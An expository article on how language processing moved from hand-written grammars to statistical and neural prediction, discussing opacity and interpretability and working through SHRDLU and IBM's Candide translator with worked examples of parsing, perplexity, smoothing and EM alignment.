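# From Grammar Rules to Neural Prediction: How Language Processing Became More Capable and Harder to Explain

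## Rules, prediction and what it means for a system to be opaque

Natural language processing (NLP) is the field that builds computer systems to analyse, translate or produce human language, including machine translation, speech recognition and chatbots. For the field's first few decades, programmers mostly wrote the grammar and vocabulary of these systems by hand. Today they train neural networks, which are large sets of connected arithmetic units, to predict text. These networks can handle far more of ordinary language than the hand-written programs could, but they are much harder to explain because no programmer wrote down the regularities they rely on.

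Both approaches are as old as the field. In *Language Models as Models of Language*, Millière (2024) describes a tension since the late 1940s between a statistical camp, which used tools from information theory, and a symbolic camp, which used tools from linguistics. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, tried to predict the next letter of an English text from the letters before it. Noam Chomsky argued that speakers build sentences by applying unconscious rules to hierarchical structures, and for a long time most of the field followed him.

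### Analysing a sentence with rules

Take the sentence "The keys to the cabinet are on the table". A rule-based program needs a dictionary, which lists "keys" as a plural noun and "to" as a preposition, and a grammar, which states how words and phrases combine. Five rules are enough here:

- a sentence is a noun phrase followed by a verb phrase;
- a noun phrase is an article followed by a noun;
- a noun phrase can also be a noun phrase followed by a prepositional phrase;
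- a prepositional phrase is a preposition followed by a noun phrase;
- a verb phrase is a verb followed by a prepositional phrase.

The program looks up each word and then joins neighbours wherever a rule allows it. "The" and "cabinet" make a noun phrase, "to" turns that into a prepositional phrase, and the prepositional phrase attaches to "the keys". When every word has a place, the program has a parse tree, a diagram of which words group into which phrases:

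```
Sentence
├── Noun phrase: The keys to the cabinet
│   ├── Noun phrase: The keys
│   └── Prepositional phrase: to the cabinet
└── Verb phrase: are on the table
    ├── Verb: are
    └── Prepositional phrase: on the table
```

The tree shows why the verb is "are". A verb agrees with the main noun of its subject, here "keys"; "cabinet" sits a level further down and doesn't affect the verb. Someone going by word order alone would match the verb to the nearest noun, "cabinet", and choose "is". Kulmizev and Nivre (2021) use this sentence, now a classic in the field, in *Schrödinger's Tree* to distinguish structure from word order.

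A program can also use a parse tree to work out the meaning of a sentence. Manning works through the example "The red apple is on the table" in *History of Natural Language Processing*, a set of Stanford lecture slides. The program looks up a logical expression for each word and combines these expressions as it moves up the tree, with one combining step for each grammar rule. The result is a formula stating that the one thing that is both red and an apple is on the one thing that is a table. If the formula is wrong, a programmer can trace the error back down the tree to the step that caused it.

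Grammar rules run into trouble when a sentence has more than one possible tree. In "she saw the man with the telescope", she may be looking through the telescope or the man may have it. The grammar permits both readings, so choosing between them requires information from outside the grammar. Linguists also disagree about what the tree should look like. Phrase-structure theories group words into phrases, as above, while dependency theories link each word directly to the word it depends on. Kulmizev and Nivre point out that converting one kind of tree into the other loses information. Millière lists the practical complaints that built up against hand-written systems: they took a lot of labour, broke on unexpected wording and handled ambiguity badly.

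### Predicting a sentence word by word

A language model does without the tree. It is a system that assigns probabilities to text, usually by predicting each next token from those before it, a token being a word or a piece of one. The chain rule of probability connects these single predictions to the probability of a whole text:

P(w₁, w₂, …, wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × P(w₃ | w₁, w₂) × … × P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

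The upright bar means "given". For the example sentence, the model multiplies the probability of "The" as the opening word by the probability of "keys" given "The", then by the probability of "to" given "The keys", and so on to the end. The rule is exact and assumes nothing about grammar, which affects only the probabilities themselves. To test whether a model respects agreement, a researcher can check whether P(are | The keys to the cabinet) is larger than P(is | The keys to the cabinet).

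The simplest way to get the numbers is to find every occurrence of "The keys to the cabinet" in a large body of text and count how often "are" comes next. Jurafsky and Martin (2026) explain in *N-gram Language Models*, a chapter of their standard textbook, that this fails for long contexts because people keep producing new sentences, and even the whole web does not contain most of them. The usual remedy was to shorten the context with an n-gram model. A bigram model uses only the previous word, and a trigram model uses the previous two. In the example, a bigram model would choose between "are" and "is" based on "cabinet" alone, and a model would have to use the previous four words to include "keys". But any particular context that long is rare in any text. Shakespeare's works contain 884,647 words in all, drawn from a vocabulary of 29,066. That vocabulary allows about 844 million different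 word pairs and some 7 × 10¹⁷ different four-word sequences, almost all of which never appear in his works.

To compare language models, researchers measure how badly each one predicts text that it has not met in training. The measure is perplexity:

perplexity = P(w₁, …, wₙ)^(−1/n)

Suppose a model gives the three words of a short text the probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. By the chain rule, the text has probability 1/64, and the cube root of 64 is 4, so the perplexity is 4. Perplexity can also be calculated from bits, the unit of information. A word with probability p carries −log₂ p bits, so the three words carry 1, 2 and 3 bits. The average is 2, and 2² is again 4. A perplexity of 4 means the model was as uncertain about this text as if it were choosing among four equally likely words at every step, so lower perplexity is better.

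Jurafsky and Martin trained three models on 38 million words of the *Wall Street Journal* and tested them on another 1.5 million. The model that ignored context had a perplexity of 962, the one that used the previous word had 170, and the one that used the previous two words had 109. Perplexities are comparable only between models with the same vocabulary, and they come out too low if test text has leaked into the training text. A lower perplexity usually goes with a better translator or speech recogniser, but does not guarantee one.

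Perplexity is also an average over every token. A model could wrongly give "is" a higher probability than "are" after "The keys to the cabinet" with little effect on its score, because such verbs make up a small share of any text. Researchers therefore can't tell from a good score which regularities of language produced it.

### What a neural network is

Counting treats each word as unrelated to the others, so a count for "keys" doesn't help with predictions about "locks". Neural networks instead represent each word as a list of numbers, called a word vector, and words with similar uses get similar lists.

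The basic part of a network is a unit that takes several numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds the results and passes the sum through a simple function. In the perceptron of 1958, an early network, the output was one if the sum exceeded a threshold and zero otherwise. A layer is a row of such units working on the same inputs, and a deep network is a stack of layers, each taking the outputs of the one below. In a language model, the top layer produces a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a last step converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one.

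The network's weights, also called parameters, stay the same once training is over. Its activations, the numbers that the units compute on the way to an answer, change with every input. The transformer, the design behind nearly all large language models today, adds an operation called attention, which mixes information from different positions in the text, but it still consists of weights and activations.

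Nobody sets the weights by hand. They start out random, and training adjusts them in small steps:

1. The network receives a stretch of text and computes probabilities for the next token.
2. The training program compares these with the token that in fact came next. If that was "are" and the network gave it a probability of 1/8, the error is 3 bits.
3. Using calculus, the program works out a slope for every weight, meaning how fast the error would grow if that weight went up a little. Because it starts from the error and works back through the layers, this step has the name back-propagation.
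4. Each weight moves slightly in the direction that reduces the error: new weight = old weight − step size × slope. With a slope of 2 and a step size of 0.01, the weight falls by 0.02.

This procedure is gradient descent. It needs units whose output changes gradually, since a hard threshold like the perceptron's has no slope to follow. Perplexity expresses the average error, measured in bits, as a number of choices, so training a language model to reduce this error also reduces its perplexity on the training text. Manning (2022), in *Human Language Understanding & Reasoning*, explains that this simple task teaches a network so much because sentence structure, the connotations of words and facts about the world all help with guessing a missing word. But no one enters the rule that a verb agrees with the main noun of its subject. If a trained network behaves as if it had that rule, the rule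 is somewhere in its weights, in a form that no one chose.

Manning's essay also divides the field's history into the usual four eras. Early explorations run from 1950 to 1969, hand-built rule systems from 1970 to 1992, statistical learning from 1993 to 2012, and neural networks from 2013 onward. These dates are approximate. The lecture slides begin the first era in 1940, and Manning allows that the more fundamental change may have come in 2018, with very large networks that learned from text without human labels.

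### Senses of opacity

A system is opaque when its users or makers cannot find out why it gave a particular output. *How the machine thinks* (Burrell, 2016), a study of mechanisms such as spam filters and credit scoring, distinguishes three reasons for this. The owner may be keeping the system secret, the person asking may lack the technical training to understand it, or the opacity may come from the nature of machine-learning algorithms and the scale at which they have to run. Disclosure solves the first problem and training the second, but the third remains even for an engineer who has a doctorate in the subject and the complete weights of a large network.

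*Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* (Creel, 2020) examines that engineer's position. Creel, a philosopher of science, distinguishes three things one might know about a program. Functional transparency is knowing which algorithm it carries out. Structural transparency is knowing how the code implements that algorithm, and run transparency is knowing what happened on one occasion, with particular data on a particular machine. Each can be present without the others. Cosmologists on the Dark Energy Survey knew what calculation they wanted and had two standard software packages for it, but they discovered coding errors in the packages only by comparing their results. Creel also describes balloon-borne telescopes, where cosmic rays flip bits in the hardware and corrupt the data of a single flight, even if the code is perfect.

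When a network gives "are" a high probability, its engineer can inspect the run by recording every activation, and understands the code that multiplies and adds. But the engineer doesn't know what algorithm the network used. It may have tracked the main noun of the subject, or merely reacted to a plural noun somewhere earlier in the sentence. Creel makes a similar point about deep networks, arguing that one can trace each neuron's response, at least in the smaller networks, and still not know why the network succeeded or how much each neuron contributed. Creel adds that people wrote the learning algorithm and understand it well, but cannot read the algorithm that the network has learned.

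*The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (Humphreys, 2009) gives an older definition, in which opacity depends on the person. A process is epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if that person does not then know all of its "epistemically relevant elements", the steps that matter for justifying the result. It is *essentially* opaque if the person, given the kind of being they are, could never know them all. Humphreys had in mind scientific simulations, which are too fast and too complex for anyone to check by hand. Creel objects that speed doesn't matter, since a log can be read afterwards, and that a reader with a complete list of steps may still not understand how they work together. Humphreys himself quotes a similar point from the physicist Steven Weinberg, that a computer following every molecule in a glass of water would produce a mountain of tape, and nobody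 would know where in it to look for turbulence or temperature.

Whether a neural network is essentially opaque depends on which of its elements count as "relevant". If every weight counts, a network with billions of them is essentially opaque to human beings, and no research will change that. If it is enough to know that the network matches the verb to the main noun, and where in the network this happens, then better tools might remove the opacity. The definition is compatible with both readings, and Humphreys allows that what is relevant depends on the kind of process.

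"Interpretability", the usual word for the opposite of opacity, also has several meanings. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) divides it into transparency, which concerns how a model works, and post-hoc explanation, which covers any other information one can extract from a model about its results. Lipton distinguishes three kinds of transparency. A model is simulatable if a person can work through it as a whole, decomposable if its separate parts make sense on their own, and algorithmically transparent if its training procedure is understandable.

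Whether a bigram model is simulatable depends on the test. Jurafsky and Martin compute the probability of "I want English food", in a model built from questions to a restaurant guide, by multiplying five numbers (0.25 × 0.33 × 0.0011 × 0.5 × 0.68, or about 0.000031). The arithmetic is easy to check, and each number is a ratio of two counts. Yet nobody could hold in mind the full table for a large vocabulary. The model is therefore simulatable if the test is stepping through one prediction in reasonable time, but not if the test is taking in the entire model at once. Creel finds both tests in Lipton's paper and argues that they differ, because one easy path through a system does not make the system transparent.

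Post-hoc explanations carry a different risk, because they can be plausible without being faithful to the process that produced the output. LIME, a well-known method, fits a simple model to the pattern of a complicated model's predictions and offers the simple model as a rationale. The terms remain unsettled. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still calls interpretability "an ill-defined concept" and sorts models by Lipton's three kinds of transparency.

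### The trade-off claim

The standard account in NLP is that neural networks brought "accuracy at the expense of interpretability", as Kulmizev and Nivre put it. Before neural networks, they write, engineers designed a model's features by hand, such as parts of speech, word endings and pieces of tree structure, and fed them into simple, often linear models. In the mid-2010s, learned word vectors replaced those features and performance rose dramatically. But because engineers no longer chose the features, it became hard to tell which properties of language a model was relying on.

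Language processing systems plausibly became harder to understand as they became more accurate, but this history does not show that accuracy requires opacity. Researchers may have concentrated on accuracy when equally good, more understandable systems were possible, and such systems may still be possible. The early rule-based systems may also have been less clear than this history suggests. Creel describes how large hand-written programs such as climate models fill up with kludges, local fixes that work for no principled reason, until even the people who wrote them cannot say what algorithm they implement. A grammar with thousands of rules and exceptions could become opaque in the same way.

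Testing the claim means asking the same three questions about a series of systems, from SHRDLU, a 1970 program that carried out English commands in a simulated world of blocks, to the language models of 2026. How does the system produce an output? How well does it perform compared with earlier systems? What can an inspector with full access find out about why it gave one output and not another? The answer to the last question may be the algorithm, the workings of the code, or only the record of a single run.

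## SHRDLU, a rule-based program that could say why it acted

Between 1968 and 1970, Terry Winograd, a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wrote SHRDLU, a program that held typed conversations about toy blocks on a table and moved the blocks on request with a one-armed robot. The robot, table and blocks existed only as a drawing on a screen. Users could also ask about the scene, define new words and ask why the program had done something.

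The first language programs had been translators. The Georgetown-IBM demonstration of 1954 turned selected Russian sentences into English with a vocabulary of 250 words and six grammar rules. Winograd (1974) recalls in *Five Lectures on Artificial Intelligence* that researchers of that period expected to translate by looking up each word and then rearranging the results. His sentences "The fish was bought by the cook" and "The fish was bought by the river" show the difficulty. They have the same form, but Japanese needs a different construction for each, and choosing the right one requires knowing that rivers don't buy things.

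In 1966 a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences strongly criticized the translation projects in its ALPAC report. Winograd (1971), in *Procedures as a Representation for Data in a Computer Program*, his report on SHRDLU, attributes their problems to a single obstacle, that the computer "didn't know what it was talking about". He therefore chose a subject so small that a programmer could write down nearly everything relevant to it.

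### From a typed command to a moved block

The published dialogue opens with the command "pick up a big red block". SHRDLU first looks up each word in a dictionary of about 200 entries. Each entry gives the word's grammatical features and its meaning. The entry for "pick", for example, marks it as a verb that can take a particle such as "up". A separate routine strips off endings, so SHRDLU finds "littlest" under "little".

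The grammar comes next. Winograd wrote it as a set of programs, one for each kind of phrase, which call one another:

1. The clause program finds a verb at the start, which suggests a command. It calls the verb-group program, which accepts "pick" as the main verb.
2. The next word is "up", and the dictionary has an entry for "pick up". That entry requires one object.
3. The clause program calls the noun-group program to find the object. "A" is singular and indefinite, so the program doesn't look for a number: English has no phrase like "a next three blocks".
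4. The noun-group program collects adjectives for as long as it finds them, here "big" and "red". It then reaches "block", a singular noun that agrees with "a".
5. No words remain and the verb has its object, so both programs finish successfully.

The result is a parse tree with labels that the rest of the system can use:

```
Clause (command): pick up a big red block
├── Verb group: pick
├── Particle: up
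└── Noun group (object, indefinite, singular): a big red block
    ├── Determiner: a
    ├── Adjectives: big, red
    └── Noun: block
```

Other routines work out the meaning during parsing. They turn the noun group into a small search program, which looks for an object that is a block, is red and is big. The verb "pick up" means grasping the object and raising the hand if there is only one, but putting the objects away in the box if there are several, as in "pick up all of your toys". Its definition therefore includes a check on whether the object is singular or plural.

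Combining grammar and meaning helps SHRDLU choose between parse trees when a sentence has two. In "put the blue pyramid on the block in the box", the parser first tries "the blue pyramid on the block" as a unit. A meaning routine immediately searches the scene for a blue pyramid on a block. There isn't one, so the parser rejects that grouping and treats "the block in the box" as the destination. The sentence about the man with the telescope needs the same kind of check. If the scene doesn't resolve the ambiguity, SHRDLU prompts the user to clarify, for instance, whether "on top of" means directly on a surface or anywhere above it.

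To act on the command, SHRDLU uses PLANNER, a programming language designed by Carl Hewitt, in which procedures achieve goals by setting smaller goals. If the user had typed "the red ball", the planner would have received the name of one particular ball. With "a big red block" it receives the description, so it can look for a matching block that is easy to reach or has nothing on it. It may drop those preferences, but never the description. In this scene the only large red block had a green one on top. Winograd's simplified versions of the procedures would produce roughly this plan:

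```
Pick up the red block
├── Grasp the red block
│   ├── Clear its top
│   │   └── Get rid of the green block
│   │       └── Put the green block on the table
│   │           ├── Find an empty space
│   │           ├── Grasp the green block
│   │           ├── Move the hand to the space
│   │           └── Let go
│   └── Move the hand to the red block and take hold
└── Raise the hand
```

SHRDLU completes its plan before moving anything. If a step is impossible, PLANNER returns to its last choice and tries an alternative, such as putting the green block on another object. The finished plan uses only three basic actions: moving the hand, grasping and letting go. On the screen, the hand puts the green block aside and lifts the red block, and the program types "OK". SHRDLU took 5 to 20 seconds to analyse and answer each sentence.

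### Answers from a stored chain of goals

As SHRDLU carries out a plan, it stores the larger goals as events. Each event has a start time, an end time and a reason, and the reason is the name of the nearest stored goal above it in the tree. If the goal came directly from the user, the reason is a special symbol for the user's request.

Later in the dialogue, the user asks for a stack made of both red blocks and either a green cube or a pyramid. SHRDLU puts a large green cube on the large red block, takes a green pyramid off the small red cube, and adds the red cube to the stack. The user then asks why it picked up the pyramid, and SHRDLU answers "to get rid of it". The user keeps asking why, and SHRDLU answers "to clean off the red cube", then "to put it on a large green cube", then that it was building the stack, and finally "because you asked me to".

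Each time the user asks "why", SHRDLU moves one step up the stored chain of goals. It finds the event, reads the goal recorded as its reason and uses a template to put that goal into English. The template for putting one thing on another is "put", the name of the first object, "on" and the name of the second. When the user asks "how", SHRDLU moves down the chain instead and lists the goals directly below. If the user asks why it dropped a block that it never dropped, SHRDLU finds no such event and replies that it can't explain a "non-existent event".

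SHRDLU's explanations are faithful because the goals they cite are the ones that triggered its procedures. Without the goal of clearing the red cube, it would not have moved the pyramid. A rationale from LIME, by contrast, comes from a separate model. In Creel's terms, the stored chain of goals provides run transparency, and anyone who reads the procedure for grasping also knows the algorithm.

But the chain covers only part of what the program did. For the stack, SHRDLU used a green cube with nothing on it. The stored event contains the times and the higher goal, but not why SHRDLU chose this cube over another. To find that out, a user would have had to read the code.

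The program couldn't read its own code either. When the user asked whether a pyramid can support a pyramid, it answered "I don't know" because the scene contained no example, even though its own procedures determined whether it could build one. When the user told it to stack two pyramids, it tried, failed and typed "I can't" without giving a reason. Its stock reply about its lowest-level actions was that it couldn't analyse how it did them.

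SHRDLU's choices in interpreting English are even harder to justify. To decide what "it" refers to, the program gives each candidate a plausibility score, with 200 extra points for the object that the previous sentence was mainly about. Winograd calls these values "fairly arbitrary but hopefully useful". An engineer can trace the arithmetic exactly but won't find a reason why the bonus is 200 rather than 150. SHRDLU often states its choice ("By 'it', I assume you mean…"), which lets the user catch a mistake.

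### What the rules left out

SHRDLU could learn a word if the user defined it in terms it already had. For example, it stopped at "steeple" until the user explained that a steeple is a stack containing two green cubes and a pyramid, and then it built one. This worked because the program already had handwritten procedures for stacks, cubes and pyramids.

Understanding ordinary text takes many kinds of knowledge. Winograd gives the example "I dropped a bottle of Coke on the table and it broke". If the speaker has just asked for the tool box, "it" is probably the table, since people don't repair Coke bottles. If the speaker has asked for furniture polish, "it" is probably the bottle. To tell which, a listener uses facts about tools, polish and spilled drinks, and guesses what the speaker wants. SHRDLU had only a little of this ability. It was programmed to assume that people don't ask questions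 they have just answered themselves, but it was not designed to handle hypothetical statements. Winograd thought that a program for translating newspapers would need all the varied knowledge that a human translator uses.

A larger vocabulary also multiplies the possible readings of a sentence. Four words with three meanings each can combine in 81 ways, and the number of possible parse trees grows steeply with sentence length. SHRDLU limited the number of readings by discarding implausible combinations early, which was much easier because its world contained only a table, a box and some blocks.

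The published dialogue makes the program look more general than it was. In an interview many years later, Winograd said he had worked through the dialogue line by line. A new question might get an answer if it resembled one in the dialogue in form and content, but he had not tried to make the program usable by other people. The dialogue is therefore a demonstration, and SHRDLU has no success rate to compare with those of later systems.

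LUNAR, which William Woods developed between 1967 and 1972, answered geologists' questions about the Apollo moon rocks, such as the average concentration of aluminium in a type of rock, by translating them into requests to a NASA database. When geologists tried it at a conference in 1971, it answered 78% of their questions correctly, and minor slips such as faulty dictionary entries caused about half of the failures. This is much stronger evidence than a prepared dialogue, because the geologists had not written the program. But LUNAR also depended on a narrow subject. Winograd points out that its database covered many samples but held only a few kinds of information about each.

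### Whether rule systems stay readable

Winograd hoped that writing knowledge as procedures would add power while keeping the "understandability of simpler rule forms". He estimated that letting a noun group consist of a number alone, as in "I want three", would take one or two more lines of code. But adding a new type of modifying clause might take a dozen small additions in different places, by someone with a deeper understanding of how the grammar was written. He also warned against handling each odd phrase with a special case in the central routines, because a heavily patched program becomes harder to change and less likely to work. He instead put the exceptions into the definitions of individual words, which kept the central routines clean but meant that a reader had to look in many more places to find out what the program would do.

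In the lectures, Winograd treats this as a general trade-off. Knowledge can be stored as separate statements in formal logic, such as "every dog has an owner", with a single proof procedure that combines them. Each statement is valid whatever else is in the system, so people can add and check them one at a time. But the proof procedure tries so many irrelevant combinations that the existing systems of this type could handle only tiny sets of facts, usually fewer than a hundred. Ordinary programs avoid this problem because the programmer decides in advance which routine runs when, but changing one routine can have far-reaching effects on others that use it. SHRDLU relied heavily on such routines, and its grammar, meaning and planning programs could all call one another.

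So hand-written systems already gave up some clarity for performance, decades before neural networks took over the field. Unlike with a neural network, a programmer could still read any SHRDLU procedure and see what it did, but it was hard to predict how hundreds of these pieces would behave together.

SHRDLU was too small to show how hard to read a large rule system can become. XCON, a commercial rule system outside language processing, is a better example. Digital Equipment Corporation used it to work out which parts a customer's computer order required. Its maintainers reported in 1987 that it had grown to about 6,200 rules, that roughly half of them changed each year, and that the system was becoming harder to change, although it still performed well. They were rewriting it in a more structured rule language. XCON shows that readable rules don't guarantee a readable system, as one would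 expect from Creel's account of kludges in climate models, but one case can't show that every large rule system becomes unreadable. Rule-based translation also continued commercially, notably in SYSTRAN, later a rival of IBM's statistical system Candide.

A user of SHRDLU could trust its explanation of why it had moved a block, because the explanation came from the goals behind the movement and the screen showed whether the block had moved. But the user could not assume from this that it understood English in general. Winograd illustrates this with ELIZA, a 1960s program that imitated a psychotherapist by rearranging the user's words. It often convinced people that it understood them, yet it would answer "I am therefore I think" with "How long have you been therefore you think". Its better replies came from the same word patterns. To find out whether SHRDLU's fluent answers relied on more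 than such patterns, someone had to read its procedures, which was still possible in 1970.

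## IBM's Candide, translation learned from counts

In the late 1980s, a group at IBM's research laboratory in New York State began building a French-to-English translator with almost none of the knowledge that Winograd thought translation required. The group's members worked on speech recognition, and none spoke French. Their system, Candide, learned to translate by counting words in a large body of text that existed in both languages.

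The text was the Hansards, the proceedings of the Canadian parliament, which by law must be in both English and French. In *Twenty Years of Bitext*, a talk about their years on the project, Brown and Mercer (2013) recalled that a colleague heard about these records from a stranger on a plane. The name Candide came from the first novel they read on a two-week French course.

In 1949 the mathematician Warren Weaver suggested translating with statistics, but the idea had long been out of favour when IBM's group took it up. An anonymous reviewer of the group's 1988 paper wrote that "the crude force of computers is not science". Brown, Cocke and colleagues (1990), in *A Statistical Approach to Machine Translation*, blamed the approach's earlier failure on slow computers and a shortage of machine-readable text.

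### Translation as decoding

The group took its central formula from speech recognition, where a program looks for the words most likely to have produced a sound signal. For translation, they treated every French sentence as an English one that a noisy channel had turned into French, and the program had to recover the English.

Call the French sentence f and any candidate English sentence e. The program needs the e with the highest P(e | f). Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for reversing a conditional probability, gives:

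P(e | f) = P(f | e) × P(e) / P(f)

The French sentence is fixed, so P(f) is the same for every candidate and can't affect which one wins. That leaves the source-channel formula:

best e = the e that maximises P(f | e) × P(e)

P(f | e) is the translation model, which scores how well the English accounts for the French. P(e) is the language model, which scores how likely the sentence is as English and needs only English text for its training. Suppose the French is "la maison bleue", and take some invented numbers:

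| Candidate | P(f \| e) | P(e) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| the house blue | 0.2 | 0.00001 | 0.000002 |
| the blue house | 0.1 | 0.0004 | 0.00004 |
| the blue sky | 0.0001 | 0.002 | 0.0000002 |

This translation model scores "the house blue" highest because it matches French word order. The language model alone scores "the blue sky" highest. Multiplying the two scores puts "the blue house" first, so each model can be fairly crude as long as the other compensates for its errors.

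A language model can often recover the order of a sentence from its words alone. Brown and colleagues took 38 English sentences of up to ten words, separated each into its words, and searched for the most probable arrangement under a trigram model. They recovered 24 sentences exactly and another 8 with the meaning intact. One of the failures turned "In our organization research has two missions" into "In our missions research organization has two".

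### The trigram model and its missing counts

Candide's main language model was also a trigram model. The estimate from raw counts is:

P(w₃ | w₁, w₂) = count(w₁ w₂ w₃) / count(w₁ w₂)

Berger, Brown and colleagues (1994), in *The Candide System for Machine Translation*, found 75,349,888 distinct trigrams in their training text. Of these, 53,737,350, or 71%, occurred exactly once. When so many trigrams occur only once, new text is bound to contain many that never appeared in training, which is known as the sparse-data problem.

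A trigram missing from the training text has a count of zero, and because the chain rule multiplies the word probabilities together, a single zero makes the probability of the whole sentence zero. Jelinek, the group's leader, explains in his published award speech, *The Dawn of Statistical ASR and MT* (2009), that a speech recogniser was therefore certain to make an error whenever a speaker used such a trigram.

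The remedy is smoothing, which reserves some probability for sequences that the training text lacks. IBM's method mixed three estimates:

P(w₃ | w₁, w₂) = λ₃ × trigram estimate + λ₂ × bigram estimate + λ₁ × frequency of w₃

The weights λ add up to one. If they are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the trigram estimate is 0 because the trigram is missing, the bigram estimate is 0.02 and the word frequency is 0.001, then the result is 0.6 × 0 + 0.3 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.001 = 0.0061, which is low but not zero. Candide also added a small constant, the same for every word in the vocabulary.

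Even with smoothing, the model couldn't use counts for one word to estimate probabilities for similar words, which word vectors later made possible. It also still predicted each word from only the two before it, so Berger and colleagues added a link grammar, a trainable grammar that connects distant words, and used it to re-rank the best candidate translations.

### Chomsky's objection and Pereira's reply

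Smoothing also matters for a famous argument against statistical models of language. In 1957 Chomsky compared "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" with the same words in reverse, "Furiously sleep ideas green colorless". He assumed that neither string, nor any part of either, had ever occurred in English conversation or writing, so any statistical model would treat both as equally remote from English. Yet English speakers recognise the first as grammatical, though nonsensical, and the second as ungrammatical. Chomsky concluded that being grammatical is not the same as being probable.

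Pereira (2000), in *Formal grammar and information theory*, replied that the argument depends on an unstated assumption, that a model must give zero probability to whatever it has never seen. This is true of raw counts but not of smoothed ones, and a smoothing method due to Alan Turing and I. J. Good had been in print since 1953. Pereira then tested the two strings with a small model that predicts each word y from the previous word x by way of hidden classes:

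P(y | x) = sum over all classes c of P(c | x) × P(y | c)

The previous word makes some classes likely, and each class makes some next words likely. The training procedure finds the classes in the text, so nobody has to label them. Such a model can give "green ideas" a reasonable probability even if the phrase never appeared in its training text, as long as words similar to "green" often came before words similar to "ideas". Pereira trained a model with 16 classes on newspaper text and calculated that Chomsky's grammatical sentence was about 200,000 times as probable as the same words in reverse order.

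This refutes the claim that every statistical model must rank the two strings equally. But it covers only one pair of strings, and Chomsky's case was broader. He also held that ranking all sequences of a given length by probability would leave grammatical and ungrammatical ones scattered throughout the list. And he pointed out that English links words across any distance, as when a whole sentence separates "if" from "then". Trigram models and Pereira's class model use only the previous one or two words, so neither can capture such links.

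The dispute continued in 2018, when Sprouse, Yankama and colleagues responded in *Colorless green ideas do sleep furiously* to a 2017 proposal to base a theory of grammar on the probabilities of word strings. Chomsky himself complained that the field had come to count "approximating unanalyzed data" as success, as Peter Norvig discusses in *On Chomsky and the Two Cultures of Statistical Learning*. Better predictions would not answer Chomsky's complaint, because it concerns whether a predictor explains anything about language.

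### Learning which words match

The translation model has to identify which French words came from which English ones. The group called a set of these links an alignment. In their example, "John does beat the dog" becomes "Le chien est battu par Jean". "John" produces "Jean", "the" produces "Le", "dog" produces "chien", and "beat" produces two words, "est battu". "Does" produces none, and the model attributes the leftover "par" to an invisible null word.

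The number of French words that an English word produces is its fertility. To score the alignment, the model multiplies the probability of each fertility by the probability of each word translation:

P(fertility 1 | John) × P(Jean | John) × P(fertility 0 | does) × P(fertility 2 | beat) × P(est | beat) × P(battu | beat) × …

It then multiplies in a probability for where each French word lands in the sentence, since French and English order their words differently.

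If someone had marked the alignments for the whole corpus, the group could have estimated all these probabilities by counting. But the Hansards contain only sentences. The group could also have estimated the alignments from the word probabilities, but it didn't have those either. Expectation-maximisation (EM) gets around this by starting from a guess and improving both in turn.

A corpus of two sentence pairs is enough to show how it works:

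- the house / la maison
- the flower / la fleur

This example uses only word-translation probabilities, leaving out the null word, fertilities and positions to keep the arithmetic short. There are three French words, so every probability starts at 1/3.

1. **Expectation.** Each French word has one count to share among the English words in its sentence, in proportion to the current probabilities. These are all equal, so every share is 1/2. "The" receives 1/2 for "la" from each pair, which makes 1, plus 1/2 for "maison" and 1/2 for "fleur". "House" receives 1/2 for "la" and 1/2 for "maison".
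2. **Maximisation.** Dividing by each English word's total gives new probabilities. The total for "the" is 2, so P(la | the) = 1/2 and P(maison | the) = 1/4. The total for "house" is 1, so P(maison | house) = 1/2.
3. **Repeat.** "Maison" now splits its count in the ratio 1/4 to 1/2, so "the" gets 1/3 and "house" gets 2/3. "La" still splits evenly. The new totals are 5/3 for "the" and 7/6 for "house", which gives P(la | the) = 3/5 and P(maison | house) = 4/7.

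| Probability | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "la" given "the" | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| "maison" given "the" | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| "la" given "house" | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.36 |
| "maison" given "house" | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

"The" occurs with "la" twice but with "maison" only once, and the procedure needs no other information. As "the" takes up more of the count for "la", "house" becomes the better explanation for "maison". The probability the model gives the French half of each pair rises from 0.11 to 0.19, then 0.20, then 0.21 over the three rounds, and it can't go above 0.25.

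EM never makes the fit worse, but it can get stuck at a local maximum, where no small change to the numbers improves the fit even though a better set exists. The form of the word-translation model rules this out. Berger and colleagues therefore trained that model first, used its results as the starting point for a richer one, and continued this way through five models. The later ones added word positions, fertilities and about 50 automatically chosen word classes for each language, and the last one excluded impossible arrangements such as two words in the same position. Training on 2,205,733 sentence pairs took about 3,600 processor-hours on fifteen workstations, or ten days if all of them ran continuously.

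Even then, the model chose the French for each English word independently of the words around it, although "run" needs a different translation in "run the program" and "run the race". For the 2,000 most common English words, the group added models that used the surrounding words.

The program translated a sentence by keeping a list of promising partial translations and extending them a word at a time, because it couldn't try every possible English sentence. Brown and Mercer recalled that a ten-word sentence took ten minutes on the early workstations.

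### Candide against SYSTRAN

The 1990 experiment used a vocabulary of only 1,000 English words. Brown and colleagues judged 48% of the system's 73 test translations reasonable. Only 5% matched the official version exactly, and 37% were ungrammatical. The system later improved. On 100 short Hansard sentences from outside the training text, the 1992 version translated 45 correctly and the 1993 version 62.

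ARPA, the US defence research agency that partly funded the work, also compared Candide with SYSTRAN, the commercial rule-based system. White, O'Connell and Carlson (1993), in *Evaluation of Machine Translation*, describe a trial of the scoring method on the 1992 translations. Nine judges who knew only English rated the translations for adequacy and fluency. For adequacy, they went through a human translation fragment by fragment and rated how much of its content they could find in the machine's version. For fluency, they rated how well-formed each sentence was. The best possible score was 1.

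| System | Fluency 1992 | Fluency 1993 | Adequacy 1992 | Adequacy 1993 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SYSTRAN | .466 | .540 | .686 | .743 |
| Candide | .511 | .580 | .575 | .670 |

Candide's English read better than SYSTRAN's but conveyed less of the original. This is unsurprising, because the formula's language model scores good English highly whether or not it matches the French. Neural translation later showed a similar imbalance. The margins are uncertain because White and colleagues found large variation within each system's scores in their trial, and because the 1992 passages were business news about mergers and acquisitions, whereas Candide had learned from parliamentary debates.

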